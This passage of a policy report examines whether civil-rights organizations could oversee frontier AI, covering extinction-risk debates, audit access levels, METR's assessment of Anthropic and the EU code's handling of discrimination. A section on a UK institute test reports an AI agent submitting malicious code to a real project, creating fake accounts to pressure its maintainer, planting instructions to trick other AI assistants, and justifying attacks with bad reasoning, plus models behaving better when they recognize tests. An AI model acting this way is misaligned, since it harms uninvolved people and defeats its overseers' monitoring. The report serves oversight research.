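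People inside the industry also issued warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and warned that AI could cause human extinction by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits* (2026). Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026).

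Some people remained unconvinced. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Philip Ball, a science writer, argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed on everyone else the story of AI destroying humanity.

The AI Now Institute has taken a similar position. Its *Press Archives* summarize what its staff told reporters that fall. Chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Senior research scientist Boyan Milanov blamed the models' rogue behavior on companies that had failed to follow standard cybersecurity protocols.

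Milanov's explanation fits the 2023 statement well because it puts the responsibility on a company, and it doesn't conflict with the warnings. If a company was careless about containing a model, and the model then attacked a stranger's computers, the company was negligent and the model was also dangerous. The incidents show that models can cause serious trouble without anyone asking them to, though not that extinction is likely.

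The argument about motives looks weaker than it did in 2023. Coxon gave up his job, so he seems unlikely to have been promoting a product. Amodei's motives are harder to judge, since a slowdown that also bound his competitors might benefit Anthropic. But a warning can be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it. The September letter also weakens the claim that fear of catastrophe leads to self-regulation, because its signatories argued that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules".

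*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the concerns of the two camps. It argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, which is similar to the slower route to disaster that Müller and Spielkamp describe. On that view, reducing present harms also helps to prevent a catastrophe. The argument is plausible, but it wouldn't help an overseer recognize a model that could design a pathogen.

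### Exceptions to the pattern

Several organizations in this field have worked on frontier models or mass harm, though usually in their own way. AI Now is the clearest example. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker warned that militaries were adapting commercial AI models for surveillance and for choosing targets. They recommended removing personal data from the models' training material, because it could help an army find people to kill, and perhaps keeping military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

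They also criticized a reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Almost no existing model exceeded these thresholds, so the rule did not cover the military uses that worried them. The Pentagon's later statement that it had used Grok in attacks on Iran suggests that their concern about military uses was justified.

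Khlaaf and colleagues treated chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a hypothetical danger that had drawn attention away from real ones. That judgment looks weaker now, given Anthropic's report of attempts to develop biological weapons. An overseer that shared it would probably investigate military contracts thoroughly but spend too little on testing whether models can help people develop pathogens.

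A second paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), gives outside overseers an argument against developers' safety frameworks. In it, Khlaaf and Myers West describe the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, that experts should measure a danger but in a democracy shouldn't decide how much of it the public must accept. They accuse AI companies and safety organizations of making that decision themselves, and of using talk of an arms race and "existential" risks as cover for weaker standards. The first accusation is largely correct, since the companies set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

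Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Hubinger's estimate implies an average yearly risk of about 1 in 100 for everyone alive, which is 100 times that limit. Even if his estimate were 50 times too high, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 5,000, still twice the limit. Khlaaf would presumably reject the estimate as unsubstantiated, but her method can accommodate catastrophic risks if someone can estimate them and an accountable body sets the limit.

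Although AI Now dismisses talk of extinction, it has also kept working on computer security, an area in which a model might do enormous damage. Its *Research Archives* list a July 2026 report, *Double Agents*, on how AI agents used for defense can magnify cyber risks.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that describes its mission as advancing civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age, has come closer to ordinary frontier policy. In comments on a March 2025 draft report about frontier models in California, it asked for four things that an overseer would need:

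- Developers should explain how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, as well as which safeguards it has.
- They should describe their tests in enough detail for independent experts to repeat them. A label such as "medium risk" isn't enough.
- Qualified outsiders should get access to some models before release.
- Developers may need to report at regular intervals, because a series of small updates can add up to a much riskier model.

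These requests are sensible, and the third addresses the delay that hampered the Upstart monitor. The center signed the July 2026 letter but not the September one. It is interested in frontier risks, though anyone judging it by those two lists would conclude otherwise.

The major civil-rights organizations are a weaker exception. In March 2024, the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, advised the Commerce Department on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. The department had asked specifically about "dual use" models, meaning those with both civilian and dangerous applications.

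The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) argued that openness would help independent auditors find discrimination and might weaken the largest companies' hold on the market. But the four organizations thought that an employer using an open model should face the same audits as any other employer, and that a system should no longer be used if its risks couldn't be reduced to an acceptable level.

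Their discussion of risk covered biased decisions in hiring, housing and similar areas, but not weapons. This left out much of the difficulty with open models, which a developer can't recall once people have copied them. Karvonen and Marks could remove racial bias from four open models because they were free to edit them, but someone else can use the same freedom to remove a model's refusal to help with an attack. Openness may still be worth the risk, but the coalition's comments gave the department little help in deciding, because they described the benefit in detail and left out the main danger.

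### Does one worry drive out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for distraction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third included only Americans, and the second split its 3,000 participants evenly between the United States and Britain.

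Each participant read either no headlines or five, with short introductions. The five were all about existential risks, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't explain the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

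The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so an asterisk marks only results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
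| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously, and it didn't reliably make them care less about anything else. The main evidence to the contrary is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop didn't reappear in Study 3, which had more participants. Every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

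These experiments are good evidence against one simple form of the distraction argument, but they provide much less evidence about institutions. A person can worry about a second problem without worrying less about the first, but foundations have limited budgets and congressional committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also answered after reading a few headlines, and months of such coverage might affect them differently.

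Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction reduce concern for present harms. The worry about a civil-rights organization as an overseer is the reverse, that attention to present harms will reduce its concern about catastrophe. Their experiments could provide some evidence on this, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks too, but the regression results in their article are for the existential headlines. Even a clear result would describe members of the public, who don't have to decide which models to inspect.

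Advocates may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for leading with more immediate problems, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, rather than extinction. An organization that wanted binding rules for frontier developers might therefore campaign on jobs even if it worried more about biological weapons, which would make its public statements a poor guide to its private priorities. The letters to Congress are somewhat better evidence, since they list what the signatories wanted legislators to do.

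### Two research communities that seldom meet

An overseer with little experience of catastrophic risks could hire experienced people if it knew where to find them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 academic conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety, AI ethics or both.

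They then mapped co-authorships among researchers with at least two papers in the collection. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If pure safety researchers and pure ethics researchers had paired up at random, the figure would have been about half. They also found that only 16.9 percent of pairs of researchers from opposite fields were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the field labels.

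The divide is real but less complete than the headline figure suggests. Of the 4,564 researchers on the map, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller classed them as "mixed", so the result depends a lot on how they defined the groups. They also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between the fields, compared with 86.4 percent when the labels were shuffled. Most of that dependence therefore seems to come from how researchers collaborate in general.

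Researchers can also learn from another field without co-authoring papers with people in it. Roytburg and Miller suggest using safety research's tools for examining a model's internals to help audit for bias. Karvonen and Marks did almost exactly that in their study of hiring.

The study covers academic authors, so it can't show whom the NAACP or the Lawyers' Committee would ask for advice. But it suggests that an organization recruiting through its existing contacts in AI ethics would meet relatively few people who work on dangerous capabilities. The organization would probably have to advertise for them or partner with a group that already employs them, much as the NAACP partnered with environmental lawyers in Southaven.

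## What it takes to examine dangerous capabilities

A specialist in dangerous capabilities tries to find out whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, usually before anyone has used it that way, and whether the developer could prevent it. A civil-rights organization overseeing this work would need to be able to make these assessments itself, or at least recognize when someone else had made them badly.

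### From a threshold to a judgment

The examiner needs a threshold precise enough to test. "Gives real help to someone building a biological weapon" is too vague, because a library also gives some help. A testable threshold specifies who the person is, what she can do without the model and how much better she must do with it. For example, a model might cross the threshold if people with a biology degree complete a harmless laboratory exercise twice as often when they can use it. An outside examiner also has to judge whether the developer's own threshold is strict enough.

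The test normally uses a stand-in for the real harm. In cybersecurity, examiners often set a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In biology, they may ask the model questions written by experts, or compare how well people do a harmless task with and without the model's help.

Finding people to work without AI is getting harder. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The results therefore probably understate the speed-up.

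A low score may only mean that the test failed to draw out the model's full ability. The model might do better with clearer instructions, more time, extra software tools or repeated attempts. If it completes a task in 5 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. A hurried tester might not make the 50 attempts that a determined attacker would.

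Models can also recognize when they are being tested, and METR reported that they typically do and behave better as a result. It was considering more realistic simulations, as well as tools that look inside a model for signs that it has recognized a test. Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, and by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all the tasks in its expanded collection. Capability examiners therefore have to keep building harder tests, while discrimination auditors can use the same formula for decades.

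A model with a dangerous ability may still be reasonably safe if filters block harmful requests and nobody can steal it. Examiners therefore test it with the filters on to see what an ordinary user could get from it, and with the filters off to see what someone who stole it could get.

Examiners also have to look beyond the product on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a developer might protect its public chatbot well but leave the computers that store the model's weights exposed. It might also let employees use a more capable internal model that the auditor never examined. To catch such problems, examiners have to read the developer's records and talk to its staff.

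### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR used such access at Anthropic to try to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research could leave less time to find and fix one model's dangers before the next model arrives.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

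METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis, a combined benchmark score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had during that period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

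The private records were less reassuring than what Anthropic had published. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

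Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a fair reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which ones served which purpose.

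Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that hosts some of them. During the assessment it also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Gyges published the criticism in September. In November METR challenged Anthropic's August report, which counts against the idea that METR is too friendly to be useful. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. A legal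 right to the computing records would have prevented Anthropic from dropping that check, and it would have been useful whether or not its holder was an expert.

### The UK institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a research organization within the British government, learned that AI agents it was testing had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the live internet. It had run a single capture-the-flag challenge 122 times across several models, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs, according to the institute's account in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions.

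In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the maintainer refused the code and that the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, its standard practice at the time, and had run Mythos 5 without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21 percent. At that rate, a tester who ran the challenge only five times would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

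In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had behaved this way. Mythos 5's reasoning had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona", so the researchers tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

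Mythos 5 attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped the task and asked directly, Mythos 5 usually needed only about four additions to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they gave similar answers about harm. The result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

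An overseer therefore can't learn much about how a model will behave by asking it. The model's written reasoning may not help either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. A monitoring system that accepted such an argument could let the attack through.

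The institute could not get clear results for some models. It left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because the model recognized the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain why it didn't.

Examining a dangerous model can endanger other people, and checking for past accidents takes a lot of work. The institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 of its own and reported three break-ins by its models. While assembling files for METR in August, it found a fourth break-in in transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million for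 Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. An outside reader can be useful just by making a company gather its records, but no outside organization could read that many transcripts without AI and a lot of computing power.

### How much access an auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model requests and see its outputs. Gray-box access also lets the auditor examine some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the auditor examine all of them. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

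| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Black-box access to several versions for a few weeks or months, with some company documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Gray-box access for months, computing records, incident history, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
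| 3. High | White-box access to all models for years, with authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous verification by several teams, with unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. At the time, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

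METR's assessment of Anthropic had several features of the second level, including months of work, internal data and staff interviews. But it addressed only one question about the company, and Anthropic withdrew the check on how it allocated its computing power. A second-level assessment would normally include records of that allocation.

### What civil-rights organizations could bring to the work

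Compared with a discrimination audit, a capability examination has much less to go on.

| | Discrimination audit | Capability examination |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | How often each group gets the job, home or loan | How much a model would add to a harm that may never have happened |
| Reference data | Other applicants' records, or matched invented résumés | Stand-in tasks and people working without the model |
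| Legal standard | Title VII and similar laws, with the four-fifths rule as a guide | Mostly thresholds that the developer wrote |
| Access needed | Decision records, or sometimes just the ability to submit résumés | Versions without safeguards, internal models and company records |
| Cost of a missed finding | People keep losing out until somebody notices | Possibly mass deaths, with no chance to correct the mistake |

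How much testing is enough depends partly on the harm a missed failure could cause. If a model behaves well in 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 runs about one time in 20. A landlord who later discovered that a tenant-screening model failed this often could reconsider the applications, but nobody could undo a pandemic that a model had helped cause. An examiner of dangerous capabilities therefore has to look for rare failures, which 100 clean runs can't rule out.

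Some skills from bias testing and civil-rights work carry over to examining dangerous capabilities. Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias by adding realistic details to a test that models had passed, and capability examiners do something similar to draw out hidden abilities. ACLU lawyers read Detroit police memos and discovered that the department had lacked a face recognition policy. Someone with that experience could check whether a developer had followed its own release procedure.

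Some criticism of technical reports requires only ordinary research skills. In May 2026 METR found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample, imprecise questions and framing of a survey about how staff used the company's models. Many social scientists at civil-rights or algorithmic-justice organizations could have raised the same objections to the survey if they had seen it.

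Civil-rights organizations could also be more independent of developers than METR is, since they mostly recruit from other professions and don't need a developer's goodwill for their main work. Corporate donations would still be a problem. Their record on publication is mixed, since the two groups in the Upstart case agreed to keep the exact results confidential. METR at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

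The usual work of civil-rights and AI ethics organizations doesn't provide the knowledge of biology and computer security needed to examine dangerous capabilities. A civil-rights lawyer can learn what a threshold means, but she can't judge whether a laboratory exercise realistically represents making a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the second level to hire subcontractors for subjects such as biosafety.

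Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for a membership organization than for a research group. The federal government's process for measuring models' cyber capabilities is classified, and the highest level of audit may require security clearances. If the NAACP's cleared staff learned something alarming, they couldn't tell the members, so the members couldn't judge whether their leaders had responded well. The organization would lose much of the accountability that made it an attractive overseer.

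A civil-rights or AI ethics organization that examined dangerous capabilities would also become a target for cyberattacks. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security afterward.

### What the missing expertise would cost

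METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It raised $13.6 million that year, almost all from donations. The same work probably costs more now, because METR was hiring heavily in early 2026. The 2024 figure also leaves out part of the computing bill, since METR says developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure model use.

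A comparable figure for civil-rights organizations is hard to isolate because their technology work is often a program inside a larger body, as with the Leadership Conference's technology center. The Upstart monitorship gives a better idea of what they have managed to arrange. Upstart could owe its monitor at most $1.75 million, or about $540,000 a year, for a single lending model. That yearly sum would pay for roughly one audit at the first level in Brundage and colleagues' table, but it would not cover one at the second.

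An overseer could hire its own examiners or pay an existing group. The costs below are for overseeing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The salary figure is an assumption, and the rest comes from METR's spending and from estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Two level-one audits of each developer, by contractors | $2.4–$4.8 million |
| One level-two audit of each developer, by contractors | At least $4 million |
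| The same level-two audits, plus five in-house specialists at $300,000 each | At least $5.5 million |
| An in-house evaluator the size of METR in 2024 | About $8 million |

A levy on the companies could easily cover any of these, but for most advocacy organizations it would be a very large new program.

Money might not be enough to hire the right people. METR's assessment took only about 27 person-weeks, but it would be hard to replace staff who can interpret a developer's internal data and whom the developer will let in. EconoTimes reported a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026): expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A civil-rights organization would compete for these people with METR, governments and the developers themselves, and would have little technical reputation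 to attract them.

Contracting is therefore more realistic, and the NAACP already works this way with environmental lawyers. But there are few qualified evaluators, and many depend on developers for access. An overseer with a legal right to inspect could end that dependence by sending in a contractor under its own authority. It would still need a few specialists of its own. If a contractor reported finding no dangerous capabilities in three weeks of testing, someone at the organization would have to know whether three weeks was long enough.

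## What catastrophe-focused oversight leaves out, and how the work could be divided

Institutions that deal with catastrophic risks tend to neglect discrimination, just as civil-rights organizations tend to neglect catastrophic risks. An evaluator hired to look for dangerous capabilities can do that job well without checking whether the model ranks Black and white job applicants differently. The clearest evidence comes from the European Union, where discrimination was on the first list of risks for frontier developers to assess, but the final rules often let developers leave it out.

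### Discrimination in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, written by independent experts with comments from about 1,000 participants, explains how. Following the code is voluntary, but it makes it easier for developers to show that they comply with the act.

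The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice named six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that every developer would have to treat as systemic. One of its examples was a model that passes illegal patterns on to the many products built on it. The second draft already put surveillance and threats to privacy and other rights in a weaker category, "additional risks for consideration".

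Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the third draft moved discrimination to an optional list. Two of them had taken part in the drafting, and the other had helped write the AI Act.

| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the main list, if large-scale and illegal |
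| Third draft, March 2025 | Four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider it but may decide that it isn't systemic |

The drafters had a legal reason for the change. The act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Even a crude hiring program can discriminate, so discrimination is not specific to such models in the way that expert help with a virus is. The drafters also thought that other laws dealt with discrimination better, and they wanted the code to resemble the safety frameworks that many companies already had.

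Civil-society groups and the act's lead negotiators objected to all of this. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, the 5Rights Foundation and others complained that developers would now select their own risks instead of having to investigate them. One of the act's explanatory paragraphs lists harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that these models could pose, so the drafters' reading, though defensible, was not the only one possible.

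Discrimination may also depend more on capability than the drafters assumed. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cited research showing that larger models can become more prejudiced against African American English even as they get better at understanding it.

CDT also found large gaps in the other laws. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk products, which can include hiring tools, but those rules mostly bind the company that sells the product. That company has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving customers technical information. If bias comes from the underlying frontier model, redesigning the product may not remove it. The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they run online platforms or search engines with at least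 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the third draft, developers would record how they looked for bias in their training data but would not have to share this with the companies building on their models.

#### What the final code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final code that deals with systemic risks, restored discrimination to the process without restoring it to the main list. A developer now has to:

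1. list the risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and mental health;
2. analyze each one, including whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale;
3. treat the risks that qualify as systemic, and add the four compulsory ones whatever the analysis showed.

Suppose a developer finds that its model favors one racial group when it ranks résumés. The problem belongs on the initial list, and it could easily spread at scale if thousands of employers use the model. But the developer could cross it off by arguing that its older models did the same thing, so the problem isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

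This decision also affects what outsiders can see. For each systemic risk, the code requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can skip this access if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than the ones Facebook's civil-rights auditors had. But if a developer has decided that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model, the code doesn't require it to let anyone test for it.

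A developer that keeps discrimination on its list can still treat it less strictly than the four compulsory risks. It must define measurable levels of danger for those four, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached, but it may use different criteria for other risks if such levels aren't suitable. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed the final code for no longer ranking systemic risks, although in practice the four still get stricter treatment. They also wanted the next review, due by 2027, to add discrimination to the code's list of systemic risks.

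The final text is still better for rights groups than the third draft. Brando Benifei, one of the act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, said that important provisions on fundamental rights had been secured, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The compulsory harmful manipulation category also mentions exploiting people based on protected characteristics, so it covers one kind of discrimination, though not a biased hiring tool.

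Rights groups took part throughout this process. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that companies developing the models made up only 4 percent of participants at the opening meeting, and other industry about a fifth. But the developers also had their own workshops with the EU's AI Office, where CSIS expected the most candid discussions. This access doesn't prove that the developers caused the change, since the drafters had a legal argument for it. The process does show that taking part gives groups little influence when they have no power to keep an item on the list.

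### The same gap in Britain and the United States

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Specializing is reasonable for a body whose work includes investigating why a model attacked a stranger's software project, but no other British body has comparable access to unreleased models. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, but it usually learns about a product after people have started using it.

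Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out discrimination as well. The code's drafters had cited as examples frameworks from nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. According to the civil-society letter, only one of these frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and Google's and Meta's omitted bias and discrimination.

The criteria in these frameworks almost guarantee that harms such as discrimination are left out. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its other criteria included whether a harm was new and whether it was instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A biased hiring tool is an old problem that harms people gradually, and an employer can sometimes reconsider the applicants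 it rejected.

Developers test for bias outside their safety frameworks. In the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic and OpenAI have published scores on a standard set of questions about stereotypes. A model that crosses a weapons threshold triggers the developer's safety framework, but a poor bias score has no comparable consequence.

California's SB 53 has a similar limit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone with a weapon or evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover a model that unfairly left 100,000 people without a job. The New York and Illinois laws also focus on severe incidents.

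Legislators have some reason to write separate laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes automated decision systems as fairly simple tools that make narrow predictions, and frontier models as more general systems whose risks were then "speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic. It notes that the two can fail or be misused in different ways.

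But an employer can now use a frontier model as its decision system, as Karvonen and Marks simulated in their hiring experiments. Discrimination law then applies mostly to the employer, and frontier AI law applies to the developer only for catastrophic risks. Neither necessarily requires the developer to check its model for bias before selling it to thousands of employers.

Proposals for outside audits could repeat the omission. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. Discrimination could fit under unintended behavior, but their summary doesn't name it, so an auditor with a limited budget could easily leave it until last.

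### Five ways to divide the work

A civil-rights organization could fill this gap in several ways, most of which don't require it to oversee everything. In the table, "block" means to suspend something until a regulator or court has heard the objection, as Amsterdam's Participation Council might have done with Smart Check.

| Arrangement | Risks examined | Who can block what | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
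| One civil-rights group as sole overseer | All in theory, mostly discrimination in practice | The group can block any release | It misses dangerous capabilities, and its approval reassures people anyway |
| Separate seats for rights and for catastrophic risks | Both | Each overseer can block a release over its own risks | More false alarms, and some risks belong to neither |
| A seat limited to rights, with matching data access | Discrimination and related harms | The group can block uses such as hiring, but not the whole model | Nobody covers catastrophic risks unless another body does |
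| No seat, but a right to complain and sue | Harms that people have noticed | Nobody can block a release in advance, though a court can act later | It comes too late for irreversible harm |
| A civil-rights group that commissions specialist evaluators | Both | The group can block a release on the evaluators' advice | The group may not recognize poor work |

An advantage of a sole overseer is that everyone knows whom to blame, but its approval could do damage. If a respected organization that knows little about biology approves a model, legislators may think somebody has checked it for biological risks.

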